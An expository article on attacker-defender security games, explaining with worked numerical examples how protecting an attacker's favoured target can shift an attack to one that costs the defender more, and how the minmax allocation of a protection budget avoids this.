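# How protecting an attacker's preferred target can shift the attack to a more damaging one

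## Two sides, two valuations of the same targets

Most organisations that guard against deliberate attack lack the resources to protect every target well, and attackers can choose where to strike. A barrier or checkpoint at one site may stop an attack or only move it elsewhere. The move tends to favour the defender if both sides rank the targets alike, because the attacker gives up the most damaging target for a less damaging one. But if they rank the targets differently, protecting the attacker's favourite can shift the attack to a target that the attacker likes less and whose loss would hurt the defender more. Researchers in risk analysis and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on the choices of others, have examined this problem mostly for terrorism, though the same reasoning applies to burglars and computer hackers.

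John Major, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, told Insurance Journal (2002) that a terrorist changes methods and targets to suit a country's defences, whereas a storm does not change course after someone builds a seawall. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, Woo draws the same contrast with earthquakes, which do not seek out the weakest building in a region, whereas terrorists may well pick the most vulnerable of several prize targets. A planner therefore cannot find the defence that lowers total loss most by taking each site's chance of attack from past records and holding it fixed, because the defence itself changes those chances.

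### The basic game

A defender divides protection among several targets, and an attacker sees the division and then chooses one target to hit. Game theorists call this a sequential game, or a Stackelberg game when they want to stress that the first player commits to a plan and the second responds to it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes one in use at Los Angeles International Airport, where a program called ARMOR uses the game to place police checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. ARMOR randomizes the placements, so the attacker in the model knows how often each spot is covered but not where the checkpoints and dogs are on a given day.

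The notation comes from Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, a report for a centre on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California. Each target has an attacker value, *a*, which is what the attacker gains from a successful attack on it, and a defender loss, *d*, which is what the defender loses from that same attack. It also has a success probability, *p*, the chance that an attack there succeeds, which falls as the defender adds protection. A failed attack gives the attacker nothing and costs the defender nothing. For any one target, then:

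- the attacker's expected gain from attacking it is *a* × *p*;
- the defender's expected loss, if the attacker does attack it, is *d* × *p*.

The attacker chooses the target where *a* × *p* is largest, and the defender expects to lose *d* × *p* there. Because the choice depends on the attacker's values (*a*) rather than the defender's losses (*d*), it need not be the target where the defender's expected loss is largest.

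The University of Chicago's *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), a classroom exercise, gives a numerical example. The defender has 100 units to spread over four targets, and an attack on a target that receives *x* units succeeds with probability (100 − *x*)/100. In one version, the defender loses 2.5 points if any target falls, while the attacker scores 4, 8, 12 or 16 depending on the target. An even split of 25 units each makes the success probability 0.75 everywhere, so the four targets are worth 3, 6, 9 and 12 points to the attacker, who chooses the fourth. The defender can lower the attacker's best payoff by spending nothing on the first target and roughly 8, 38 and 54 units on the others, each of which is then worth about 7.4 points to the attacker. This is the minmax allocation, the division of protection that makes the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible.

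Bier adds some assumptions that most later work keeps. The attacker gets one attack, perhaps because it uses up the available resources or exposes the people behind it. Each additional dollar spent on a target buys less safety than the one before, and no finite sum makes the target perfectly safe. The "targets" may be places or methods, such as a nuclear and a biological attack on the same city. The attacker's values do not change when the defences change. This last assumption excludes hackers who break into well-guarded systems for the challenge, and *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts...* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) points to the same gap for terrorists who seek the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site. For such attackers, protection may raise *a* even as it lowers *p*, and could attract the attack it was meant to prevent.

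How well the game describes real attackers is a separate question. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) surveyed 127 journal articles from the previous fifteen years and found that most assume perfect rationality and complete information, meaning that the attacker calculates without error and the defender knows what the attacker wants.

Deflection here means a change of target in response to protection. It is harmful when it raises the defender's expected loss relative to some baseline. The baseline can be the expected loss just before the switch, when protection had already made the first target safer, or the expected loss with no protection at all. The same switch can be harmful relative to one baseline but not the other.

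Deterrence means that protection or threats lead the attacker to attack nothing. Bier models this by giving the attacker an outside option, *K*, which is what the attacker gets by not attacking. *K* can represent the resources an attack would consume, the retaliation or loss of foreign aid it would bring, or the chance to attack another country. Only targets where *a* × *p* exceeds *K* are at risk. If *K* is zero, the attacker always attacks something, and protection can make the attack less likely to succeed or shift it to another target, but cannot prevent the attempt.

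### Why the valuations differ

Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, distinguish a "same-value" attacker, who values every target as the defender does, from a "different-value" attacker, who does not. A defender facing a same-value attacker plays a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Such games are mathematically convenient but unusual. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the security games that agencies have deployed are not zero-sum.

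Writers on terrorism most often cite publicity as the reason the two sides value targets differently. Bier cites a remark by Woo that if a strike on America is to inspire al-Qaeda's followers, "the target should be recognizable in the Middle East". By that reasoning, the Statue of Liberty or the Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland would attract an attacker far more than the deaths and economic damage from an attack there would explain, while a chemical plant unknown abroad would attract one less than the potential damage suggests.

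The remark may give symbolism too much weight. Libicki, Chalk and Sisson (2007), in *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences*, compared four hypotheses about al-Qaeda's aims with 14 major attacks, a survey of terrorism experts and the group's own statements. The hypotheses that al-Qaeda attacks to coerce and to do damage fitted best, and the hypothesis that it attacks to rally supporters fitted less well. An attacker bent on damage has values closer to the defender's losses, but the two need not coincide, because the attacker may judge damage differently. Woo's own list of what makes a target useful to al-Qaeda includes symbolic value and name recognition as well as economic and human loss. It seems safer to conclude that *a* and *d* often rise together, but that *a* includes things that *d* does not.

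The difficulty of an attack also makes the two sides value targets differently. An attack that takes years of preparation and many recruits is worth less to the attacker than an easy one that does the same harm, but the defender's loss is the same. Bier includes the cost of mounting an attack in the attacker's value for a target. Mathews and Lowenberg subtract a fixed cost separately and make it equal for all targets, so in their model it affects whether the attacker strikes but not which target it chooses. When costs differ between targets, as they usually would, they also affect the choice of target.

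An attacker's ignorance can have the same effect as a difference in aims. Bier and Gutfraind consider ten American urban areas, each with one major airport. The defender cares about departures, but the attacker does not know which airports are busiest and chooses by city population. Protection is assumed to be perfect. With nothing protected, the attacker chooses Los Angeles, the most populous, and disrupts an airport with 248,000 of the ten airports' 1,943,000 yearly departures. A defender who has not understood the attacker's rule protects O'Hare in Chicago first, because it has 375,000 departures. This gains nothing, since the attacker still chooses Los Angeles. The attack moves only when the defender also protects Los Angeles, and it then falls on La Guardia in New York, which has 166,000 departures.

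The same figures imply a worse outcome, which Bier and Gutfraind do not work out. If a defender guessed the attacker's rule and protected Los Angeles and La Guardia because they headed the attacker's list, the attack would shift to O'Hare, since Chicago comes third by population. The loss would be 375,000 departures, compared with 248,000 with no protection.

The defender may not know all of the attacker's aims. Bier allows for motives that the defender "may not even fully comprehend", and Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, treat this uncertainty as one of the main difficulties in dividing a protection budget. It keeps the defender from knowing in which direction the two sides' valuations differ, though it does not itself cause the difference. The defender therefore cannot tell whether deflecting an attack from a given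 target would help or hurt.

### How the problem entered the literature

The idea that defences push attacks elsewhere is older than the problem of differing valuations. Mathews and Lowenberg trace it to 1988 work by Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan on two governments facing one terrorist group, in which each government's precautions drive attacks towards the other. A single defender responsible for every target, by contrast, has to count the losses wherever they fall.

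After the attacks of September 2001, insurers wanted models of terrorism risk, and Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, built one using tools from wartime operations research, including game theory. According to Bier, Major's model gives attacker and defender the same valuations. Under that assumption, added protection cannot cause harmful deflection. The attacker picks the target with the largest *a* × *p*, which also has the largest *d* × *p*, and extra protection at one target, with none taken away elsewhere, cannot raise that maximum. Bier and Gutfraind give an example using estimates of property loss, in which they treat each city as a single target. An attack on New York costs $413 million. Once the defender protects New York, the attack moves to Chicago and costs $115 million, so the deflection reduces the loss.

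Bier thought it unrealistic to assume that attacker and defender value each target equally. In the 2005 report their values may differ, and the defender knows only how likely the attacker's various possible values are. When the report came out, the US Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the money for terrorism preparedness, and critics complained that Wyoming received more per head than New York. Bier warned that heavy spending on relatively low-risk targets can do more harm than wasting money. It can deflect attacks to targets that at first attracted the attackers less but that damage the defenders more. Terrorists kept away from their usual targets might turn to methods that are harder and bring less publicity but kill more people. Bier suggested that occasional small or moderate attacks might be a sign that a defence is working.

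The warning only partly applies to the argument over grants. Money spent protecting a rural county that no attacker would choose is wasted, but it deflects almost no attacks, because an attack there was already unlikely. Protection is more troubling when the attacker values a target highly and the defender does not, as with a famous monument that could be rebuilt, because it could shift the attack to something the defender values more. A defender might well protect the monument heavily because an attack there seems likely.

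Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2007) was published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. An article of the same title by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) sets out the full mathematical model.

### A two-target example

Two targets are enough to show the problem. Target 1 might be a famous monument and target 2 a chemical plant that few people abroad have heard of. The numbers are invented, and both targets start with no protection.

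| | Attacker value (*a*) | Defender loss (*d*) | Success probability (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 6 | 100 | 1 |

The attacker's 10 and the defender's 40 are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully compared. Only each side's relative values for the two targets matter. The attacker prefers target 1, valuing it at 10 and target 2 at 6, while the defender would lose two and a half times as much at target 2 as at target 1.

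Let the outside option *K* be zero for now, so that the attacker is sure to attack something. Attacking target 1 is worth 10 × 1 = 10 to the attacker, and attacking target 2 is worth 6 × 1 = 6. The attacker therefore starts with target 1, and the defender's expected loss is 40 × 1 = 40.

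## When a shifted attack does more damage

Suppose the defender adds protection at the monument (target 1) but not at the chemical plant (target 2). An attack on the monument is now worth 10 × *p*₁ to the attacker and an attack on the plant is still worth 6, so the attacker keeps choosing the monument as long as *p*₁ is above 0.6. Over that range, added protection reduces the expected loss, 40 × *p*₁, from 40 towards 24. Below 0.6 the attacker prefers the plant, where an attack is certain to succeed, and the expected loss jumps to 100. Further spending on the monument then has no effect, because the attacker no longer targets it.

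| *p*₁ | Worth of attacking the monument | Worth of attacking the plant | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 | 6 | monument | 40 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 6 | monument | 32 |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | 6 | monument | 24.4 |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 6 | plant | 100 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 6 | plant | 100 |

### The threshold and the ratio

In general, the attacker leaves target 1 when *a*₁ × *p*₁ drops below *a*₂ × *p*₂, that is, when

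*p*₁ < *a*₂ × *p*₂ / *a*₁.

Just before the move *p*₁ is almost exactly at this threshold, so the defender expects to lose *d*₁ × *a*₂ × *p*₂ / *a*₁. Just after it, the defender expects to lose *d*₂ × *p*₂. The loss rises at the switch if the second amount is larger than the first, and dividing both by *a*₂ × *p*₂ reduces that condition to

*d*₂ / *a*₂ > *d*₁ / *a*₁.

Each side of the inequality is the defender's loss per unit of attacker gain. At the threshold, the attacker gains the same from either target, so the attack with the higher ratio does the defender more damage. The ratio is 100/6, or about 16.7, for the plant and 40/10, or 4, for the monument. The inequality doesn't include the plant's success probability, which affects when the attack shifts and how much the defender's loss changes, but not whether the loss rises or falls. Mathews and Lowenberg derive the same condition in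 another form, comparing the ratio of the defender's two losses with the ratio of the attacker's two values.

A defender may care more about whether the protection was worth adding. If *d*₂ × *p*₂ exceeds the loss before any protection, which was *d*₁ times the original *p*₁, the defender would have done better to leave the monument unprotected. This condition is harder to meet than the ratio condition, because the attacker originally chose target 1 and so the original *p*₁ cannot have been below the threshold. A switch that leaves the defender worse off than with no protection therefore always raises the loss at the moment it happens. However, a switch can raise the loss at that moment without leaving the defender worse off than with no protection, as some different values for the plant show.

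| Defender loss at the plant (*d*₂) | *d*₂ / *a*₂ (monument: 4) | Loss with no protection | Loss just before the switch | Loss after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7 | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| 30 | 5 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

At 100, the switch leaves the defender worse off than with no protection and worse off than just before the switch. At 20, it leaves the defender better off than in either case. At 30, the defender is better off than with no protection but worse off than just before the switch. In that case, the defender could have spent less by stopping just above 0.6, and would have expected to lose about 24 instead of 30. Someone who compared only the start and the end would miss this and call the protection a success.

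Harmful deflection can occur even when both sides rank the targets in the same order, as they do when *d*₂ is 30 and both put the monument first. It depends on how far each side's valuation drops from one target to the next. When protection drives the attacker from its favourite target, the ratio condition always holds if the two sides rank the targets in opposite orders, but it may or may not hold if they rank them in the same order.

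Two of Mathews and Lowenberg's examples show that whether a switch hurts the defender can depend on how much the attacker values the second target. In both, a successful attack would cause the defender a loss of 1 at the first target and 0.8 at the second, and the attacker also values the first target at 1. When the attacker values the second target at 0.5625, the protection levels they calculate make either attack worth 0.5 to the attacker. The defender would lose 0.5 at the first target and 0.71 at the second, so a switch from the first to the second would hurt the defender. When the attacker values the second target at about 0.82, either attack is worth 0.545 to the attacker. The defender would then lose 0.545 at the first target and 0.533 at the second, so the same switch would help slightly.

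The condition changes if the attacker can put more effort into a well-guarded target. Mathews and Lowenberg model a case in which expected damage depends on the attacker's share of the resources that the two sides commit to a target, and every unit of effort reduces the attacker's payoff. The loss then rises at the switch if *d*₂/*d*₁ exceeds the square root of *a*₂/*a*₁, rather than *a*₂/*a*₁ itself. In the running example, *a*₂/*a*₁ is 0.6, and its square root is about 0.77. The loss just before the switch would be about 31 instead of 24, because the attacker works harder at the monument before giving up on it. If the defender's loss at the plant were 30, the switch would lower the loss very slightly instead of raising it by 6.

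### How sharp the jump is

At *p*₁ = 0.6 the attacker is indifferent. Models usually settle such ties in the defender's favour. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) describes this convention as standard in security games. Mathews and Lowenberg justify it by pointing out that the defender could always break the tie with a tiny change in protection. Here the defender could set *p*₁ to 0.601 and expect to lose 24.04 instead of 24.

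That is mathematically reasonable, but it puts the defender's best position right at the edge of a jump to 100. It also assumes the attacker always picks the better target, however small the difference. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) argues that, in games with several defenders, such sharp breaks in payoffs are often hard to justify in practice.

One way to soften the break is the logit rule, in which a player usually takes the better option but sometimes errs, and errs more often when the options are close. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply it mainly to the defender. Suppose instead that the attacker in the running example follows it, and chooses the plant with probability

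1 / (1 + e^(10*p*₁ − 6)).

The exponent is the difference in value between the two attacks. With no protection, the attacker chooses the plant by mistake about 2 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 41. As the defender protects the monument more, the expected loss falls only to about 39, at a *p*₁ of roughly 0.87, and then rises. When *p*₁ has fallen to 0.6, the attacker chooses each target half the time and the expected loss is 62.

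The change is now gradual instead of sudden, and nearly all the benefit of protecting the monument is gone. How much is lost depends on how often the attacker errs, and the error rate here is invented. Still, if misjudging the threshold does this much harm, a defender would be unwise to aim just above it.

### When added protection cannot raise the loss

The two sides need not value every target alike for added protection to be safe. It is enough that the defender's losses are proportional to the attacker's values. This means that *d* = *k* × *a* at every target, for a single positive number *k*. The proof is short:

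1. The attacker chooses the target with the largest *a* × *p*. Call that largest value *M*.
2. At that target the defender's expected loss is *d* × *p* = *k* × *a* × *p* = *k* × *M*.
3. Added protection lowers *p* at some targets and raises it at none. No target's *a* × *p* goes up, so *M* does not go up, and neither does the loss *k* × *M*.

In the running example, the valuations would be proportional if the defender's loss at the plant were 24, since both ratios would then be 4. The expected loss would fall from 40 to 24 as *p*₁ fell to 0.6, and would stay at 24 after the attack moved to the plant.

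Proportionality is also the only case in which adding protection can never raise the defender's loss, whatever protection is already in place. If two targets have different ratios, some arrangement of protection makes the attacker slightly prefer the target with the lower ratio. Adding a little more protection to that target then shifts the attack to the other one and raises the loss.

The proof holds only if the defender adds protection without taking it from another site. Azim and Abdallah study two sites where the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, which is the proportional case with *k* equal to 1. The defender has a fixed budget, so protecting one site more means protecting the other less. If the sites are each worth 1 and *x* units of protection reduce an attack's chance of success to e^(−*x*), splitting a budget of 2 units evenly gives an expected loss of 0.37. Moving everything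 to the first site leaves the second unprotected and raises the expected loss to 1. Moving protection can therefore increase the damage even when the attacker and defender value the sites identically.

A defender does not always need a different defence when the attacker's aim differs from its own. In *Defender–Attacker Games with Asymmetric Player Utilities* (Zhai, Peng and Zhuang, 2020), the defender wants a system to survive, while the attacker wants to destroy as many of the system's parts as possible. A cautious defence, chosen without knowing the attacker's aim, is still the best one if the contest intensity is below one, which means roughly that outspending the other side improves the odds only modestly.

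### More than two targets

With many targets, an attacker driven from target 1 moves to target *j*, the one with the highest *a* × *p* among the rest. The attack moves when *p*₁ falls below *a*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ / *a*₁, and the loss rises at the switch if *d*ⱼ/*a*ⱼ is larger than *d*₁/*a*₁. The loss ends up higher than it was without protection if *d*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ is larger than *d*₁ times the original *p*₁. Targets the attacker ranks below *j* do not matter yet, however much the defender would lose there.

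If the running example also includes an unprotected bridge, with an attacker value of 8 and a defender loss of 20, protecting the monument shifts the attack to the bridge once *p*₁ drops below 0.8. At that point, the expected loss falls from 32 to 20. The attacker won't choose the plant as long as the bridge is the more attractive target.

But suppose the defender, encouraged by this, brings *p*₁ down to 0.5 and starts work on the bridge. Reducing an attack's probability of success there to 0.75 lowers the expected loss to 15. Below 0.75, the attacker switches to the plant, and the expected loss rises from 15 to 100. Because earlier successful deflections are no evidence that the next one will succeed, the defender has to repeat the test at each step, replacing target 1 with the target currently under threat.

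Wang and Bier list the population and expected property loss from terrorism for ten American urban areas, which provide a less artificial example for the test. Suppose the defender cares about property and the attacker chooses targets by population.

| Urban area | Population (attacker value) | Expected property loss (defender loss) | Loss per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 9.52 million | $34 million | $3.6 million |
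| New York | 9.31 million | $413 million | $44.3 million |
| Chicago | 8.27 million | $115 million | $13.9 million |

The attacker initially targets Los Angeles. New York has almost as many people, so reducing the chance of success in Los Angeles by only a little over 2 per cent moves the attack to New York and raises the loss from about $33 million to $413 million. If the defender then protects New York too, while guarding Los Angeles well enough to keep the attacker away, the attack moves to Chicago. That switch lowers the loss from about $367 million to $115 million, which is still more than three times the $34 million at the start. A real attacker is unlikely to choose by population alone, and the near-tie between the two largest cities makes the first switch unusually easy to trigger. Near-ties are plausible, though, when a country has several large cities or many similar public buildings.

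### Protecting the attacker's next choice

The defender can delay the jump by protecting the plant as well. If *p*₂ is 0.5, an attack on the plant is worth 3 to the attacker, who keeps targeting the monument until *p*₁ falls below 0.3. The expected loss just before the switch is 40 × 0.3 = 12, half the lowest expected loss the defender could reach by protecting the monument alone.

The barriers at the plant stop nobody as long as the attacker stays at the monument, but they make it safe to add more protection at the monument, which could otherwise shift the attack to the plant. An auditor who credited each barrier only with the attacks it had stopped would miss this benefit and call the plant's barriers a waste.

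They do not remove the danger altogether. The ratio condition does not depend on *p*₂, so a switch to the plant is still harmful. Once *p*₁ drops below 0.3, the expected loss rises from 12 to 50, which is more than the 40 with no protection. To ensure that misjudging the threshold cannot make the expected loss higher than it was with no protection, the defender has to lower *p*₂ to 0.4, which brings the expected loss after a shift down to 40. The threshold for *p*₁ is then 0.24.

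With a fixed budget, protecting the plant leaves less money for the monument. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that the minmax allocation is then the best way to divide the budget.

A defender who can do nothing to protect the plant should limit protection of the monument. Bier calls such an asset "too secure" and notes that a defender might do better to throw resources away than to add them to it. In the running example, a free improvement that lowered *p*₁ from 0.65 to 0.5 would raise the expected loss from 26 to 100, so the defender should refuse it. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson similarly find that a defender who does not know the attacker's values sometimes prefers to leave a location more vulnerable, even when making it safer costs nothing. A government would probably struggle to defend such a choice in public after an attack on the monument. Protecting the plant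 is easier to explain, which is a practical reason to consider it first.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation of harmful deflection here assumes that the attacker can switch targets, sees the protection, has fixed values and will attack something. In practice, any of these assumptions may be false.

An attacker with a grudge against one site, or with equipment suited only to that site, cannot switch. Against such an attacker, more protection at the monument always lowers the loss, to 20 at a *p*₁ of 0.5 and to 4 at 0.1. A defender may face some attackers who can switch and some who cannot. At a *p*₁ of 0.5, the expected loss is 100 from those who can and 20 from those who cannot, so this much protection is better than none if fewer than a quarter of attackers can switch. It is better than stopping just above 0.6, where the loss is 24, only if fewer than 5 per cent can switch.

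An attacker who neither sees nor guesses that the monument is protected has no reason to switch targets, so the loss again falls without a jump. Correctly guessing that the protection is there has the same effect as seeing it.

The assumption that protection doesn't change a target's value to the attacker leaves out attackers who seek prestige by hitting well-guarded targets. Suppose that halving the success probability at the monument raises its value to the attacker from 10 to 14. An attack there is then worth 7, still more than the plant's 6. The attack stays at the monument and the expected loss is 20, so the attacker's taste for a challenge helps the defender. But it also makes protecting the plant risky. If protection lowered *p*₂ to 0.8 but raised the plant's value to the attacker to 13, an attack on the plant would be worth 10.4, more than one on an unprotected monument. Protecting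 the plant would then draw the attack there, at an expected loss of 80.

An attacker who can choose not to attack may never switch to the plant. With an outside option *K* of 7, the plant is not worth attacking, so once *p*₁ falls below 0.7 the attacker stays away and the expected loss drops from 28 to zero.

The derivation also assumes that protecting one target does nothing for the others. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, contrasts such "independent" sites with border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. A measure that halved both success probabilities would make the monument worth 5 to the attacker and the plant worth 3. The attacker would still choose the monument, and the defender's expected loss would be 20. If the attacker has no outside option, the choice between two targets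 depends only on the ratio of their success probabilities, so a measure that lowers both in the same proportion cannot shift the attack.

In the basic game, the attacker faces no penalty for a failed attack. Iqbal and colleagues allow for one, such as the loss of the people involved. If the penalty were 2 at either target, an attack on the monument would be worth 10 × *p*₁ − 2 × (1 − *p*₁), and the attacker would switch to the plant when *p*₁ fell to about 0.67 instead of 0.6. The defender could therefore protect the monument less before the attack moved, and the lowest loss the defender could achieve would be about 27.

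Iqbal and colleagues mainly study repeated attacks in which a successful attack destroys its target. Protection can then make a target more attractive. Suppose that destroying an asset is worth 10 to the attacker now, but will be worth 12 in later attacks if the asset survives. The attacker does better if the first attack fails, and protection makes failure more likely. In their example with three assets and two rounds of attack, once future attacks matter enough, the defender stops protecting the asset that a short-sighted defender would protect most heavily, and leaves part of the budget unspent.

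## The best defence when the attacker's valuations are known

The defender does best to split its budget between the monument and the chemical plant using the minmax allocation, which keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. Powell proved in 2009 that the defender can find this allocation from the attacker's values alone. Spending everything on the monument would shift the attack to the plant, and spending everything on the plant would leave the monument as exposed as before.

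By Powell's theorem, the defender's best allocation is the one that minimizes the attacker's maximum payoff. This is obvious in a zero-sum game, where the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, but the theorem also covers games in which the two sides value the targets differently. The minmax allocation usually leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's losses matter only in breaking this tie, when the attacker strikes the target that harms the defender least.

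When the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, the defender has only one best way to divide its resources, and neither side has to randomize. This is simpler than many results in older work on similar games called Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several fronts at the same time. The solutions to those games often require both sides to randomize in complicated ways.

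### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the defender has 0.8 units of protection to divide between the monument and the plant, and the probability that an attack on either target succeeds is 1 minus the protection assigned to it. This ignores diminishing returns, which would complicate the arithmetic without changing the method.

1. An attack on the monument is worth 10 × (1 − *x*₁) to the attacker and an attack on the plant is worth 6 × (1 − *x*₂), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.8.
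2. The larger of these two payoffs is as small as possible when they are equal. If they differed, the defender could lower the larger one by moving some protection to that target.
3. Setting them equal gives 10 − 10*x*₁ = 1.2 + 6*x*₁, so *x*₁ = 0.55 and *x*₂ = 0.25.
4. The success probabilities are then 0.45 and 0.75, and either attack is worth 4.5 to the attacker.

The defender now loses 40 × 0.45 = 18 if the attacker strikes the monument and 100 × 0.75 = 75 if the attacker strikes the plant. The attacker is indifferent between the two and, by the theorem, strikes the monument.

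| Spent on the monument | Spent on the plant | Worth of attacking the monument | Worth of attacking the plant | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 6 | plant | 100 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.8 | plant | 80 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | monument, by the tie rule | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 6 | 3.6 | monument | 24 |
| 0.14 | 0.66 | 8.6 | 2.0 | monument | 34 |
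| 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.2 | monument | 40 |

A defender who ignored the attacker's valuations and minimised its own worst loss would spend about 0.14 on the monument and 0.66 on the plant. It would then lose about 34 whichever target the attacker chose. Knowing that the attacker prefers the monument lets the defender reduce this loss to 18.

The best place for additional protection depends on the size of the budget. The first 0.4 units all go to the monument, and each tenth of a unit lowers the expected loss by 4. Beyond that point, the plant is as attractive to the attacker as the monument, so the defender has to protect both. Five-eighths of every further unit goes to the plant, because a given amount of protection reduces the attacker's payoff less there than at the monument. Each tenth of a unit now lowers the expected loss by only 1.5. If each tenth of a unit cost the defender 2, on the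 same scale as the losses, the defender should stop at 0.4 units.

### Why the rule works

A short proof shows why the defender's losses do not affect how protection is divided. Let *M* be the attacker's best payoff under the minmax allocation. Every target that the attacker values above *M* gets just enough protection to bring *a* × *p* down to *M*, and the others get none. If the defender had brought the attacker's payoff from one of the protected targets below *M*, it could have used the surplus protection elsewhere and made *M* smaller. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar proof for guards who move between targets.

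1. Take any other division of the same budget, and call the target that the attacker then chooses *t*. Since *M* is the smallest best payoff the defender can impose, the attack on *t* is worth at least *M* to the attacker.
2. The defender's loss at *t* is the attacker's payoff there multiplied by *d*/*a*, the loss per unit of attacker gain. The loss is therefore at least *M* × *d*/*a*.
3. Under the minmax allocation, an attack on *t* is worth exactly *M*, so it would cost the defender exactly *M* × *d*/*a*.
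4. The attacker strikes the least costly of the equally attractive targets, so the loss under the minmax allocation is no higher than this. No other division can do better.

The proof implies that the defender should first allocate protection according to the attacker's values. It should then make one of the equally attractive targets very slightly more attractive than the rest, choosing the one with the lowest *d*/*a*, the ratio that determined whether a shifted attack was harmful. In the running example, that target is the monument.

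If the loss at the plant rose from 100 to 10,000, the best division would still be 0.55 and 0.25. If it fell to 20, the division would be the same except for a slight reduction in the plant's protection. The defender would make that reduction to draw the attack to the plant, because it would now prefer the expected loss of 15 there.

A larger budget cannot raise the expected loss if the defender allocates it by this rule. Extra protection lowers *M* and may add targets to the group the attacker finds equally attractive, which gives the defender more choice about where the attack falls. The attack may still move, but only to a target where the defender loses less.

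An additional target can even help the defender. The unprotected bridge from the earlier example has an attacker value of 8 and a defender loss of 20. If the defender splits the budget of 0.8 into roughly 0.44 for the monument, 0.30 for the bridge and 0.06 for the plant, each attack is worth about 5.6 to the attacker. The defender leaves the bridge slightly more attractive than the other two targets, which draws the attack there, and expects to lose about 14, compared with 18 when there was no bridge to defend. The bridge helps because its value to the attacker is high relative to the defender's loss.

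### The classroom game under both scorings

The four-target exercise from the University of Chicago has two scorings, and the defender has 100 units in both. In the scoring described earlier, the attacker gets 4, 8, 12 or 16 points, depending on the target, and the defender always loses 2.5. In the alternative, the targets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the defender, and the attacker gets 10 points for destroying any of them. The attacker's values in the first scoring are in the same proportions as the defender's in the second, which makes the two easy to compare.

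When the attacker's values differ, the defender must find the attacker's payoff *M* at which the required protection adds up to 100 units. If the first target gets nothing, the other three need shares of 1 − *M*/8, 1 − *M*/12 and 1 − *M*/16. These sum to 1 when *M* is about 7.38, which is more than the 4 points available at the first target, so leaving it unprotected was correct. The defender puts about 7.7, 38.5 and 53.8 units on the other three. The attacker then finds all three equally attractive, and an attack on the fourth does the least expected damage to the defender because that target has the most protection.

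When the attacker values all targets equally but the defender does not, the minmax allocation splits protection evenly. The fourth target gets no more protection than the first, even though it is worth four times as much to the defender. Any target with less than an equal share would attract the attack, and the defender wants the attack to fall on the first target.

| Scoring | Basis of the division | Units on targets 1 to 4 | Target attacked | Expected loss |
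|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's values differ | defender's losses | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 1.88 |
| Attacker's values differ | attacker's values | 0, 7.7, 38.5, 53.8 | 4 | 1.15 |
| Defender's losses differ | defender's losses | 0, 7.7, 38.5, 53.8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Defender's losses differ | attacker's values | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 0.75 |

A student who protects the target the defender values most gets the wrong answer under both scorings. The mistake does fairly little harm here because the attack happens to fall on the target the defender would have chosen anyway, although that target has less protection than it could have had.

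### Relying on the attacker to break a tie

A slight change in the attacker's judgement matters most at the minmax allocation. In the running example, the attacker is indifferent between the monument and the plant, but the defender loses 18 if the monument is attacked and 75 if the plant is. An attacker who knew the defender's losses and had any wish to hurt the defender would choose the plant.

The usual convention of settling ties in the defender's favour gives a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium. Kiekintveld and colleagues adopt it partly because the "weak" version, in which an indifferent attacker does what is worst for the defender, may not exist. In the running example, if ties go against the defender, it can hold the loss to 18.1 or 18.01 by leaving the monument a little more attractive to the attacker, but it can never reach 18, so there is no best allocation.

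A defender who has to allocate whole units cannot get arbitrarily close to the tie, so rounding can decide which target is attacked. In the first classroom scoring, rounding the division to 0, 8, 38 and 54 units makes the third target the most attractive, at 7.44 points against 7.36 for the second and fourth, and the defender expects to lose 1.55. Moving one unit from the fourth target to the third brings the attack back to the fourth and lowers the expected loss to about 1.18. The defender does better here by taking protection away from the target where they would rather be attacked, and someone who looks at each target separately is unlikely to think of this.

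A margin of safety adds little to the expected loss compared with the jump it guards against. To make the monument worth one full point more to the attacker than the plant, the defender spends about 0.49 on the monument and 0.31 on the plant, and its expected loss is 20.5. The margin adds 2.5 to the expected loss, whereas an attack on the plant at the tie would add 57. The margin is therefore worthwhile if it removes even a 5 per cent chance of that attack.

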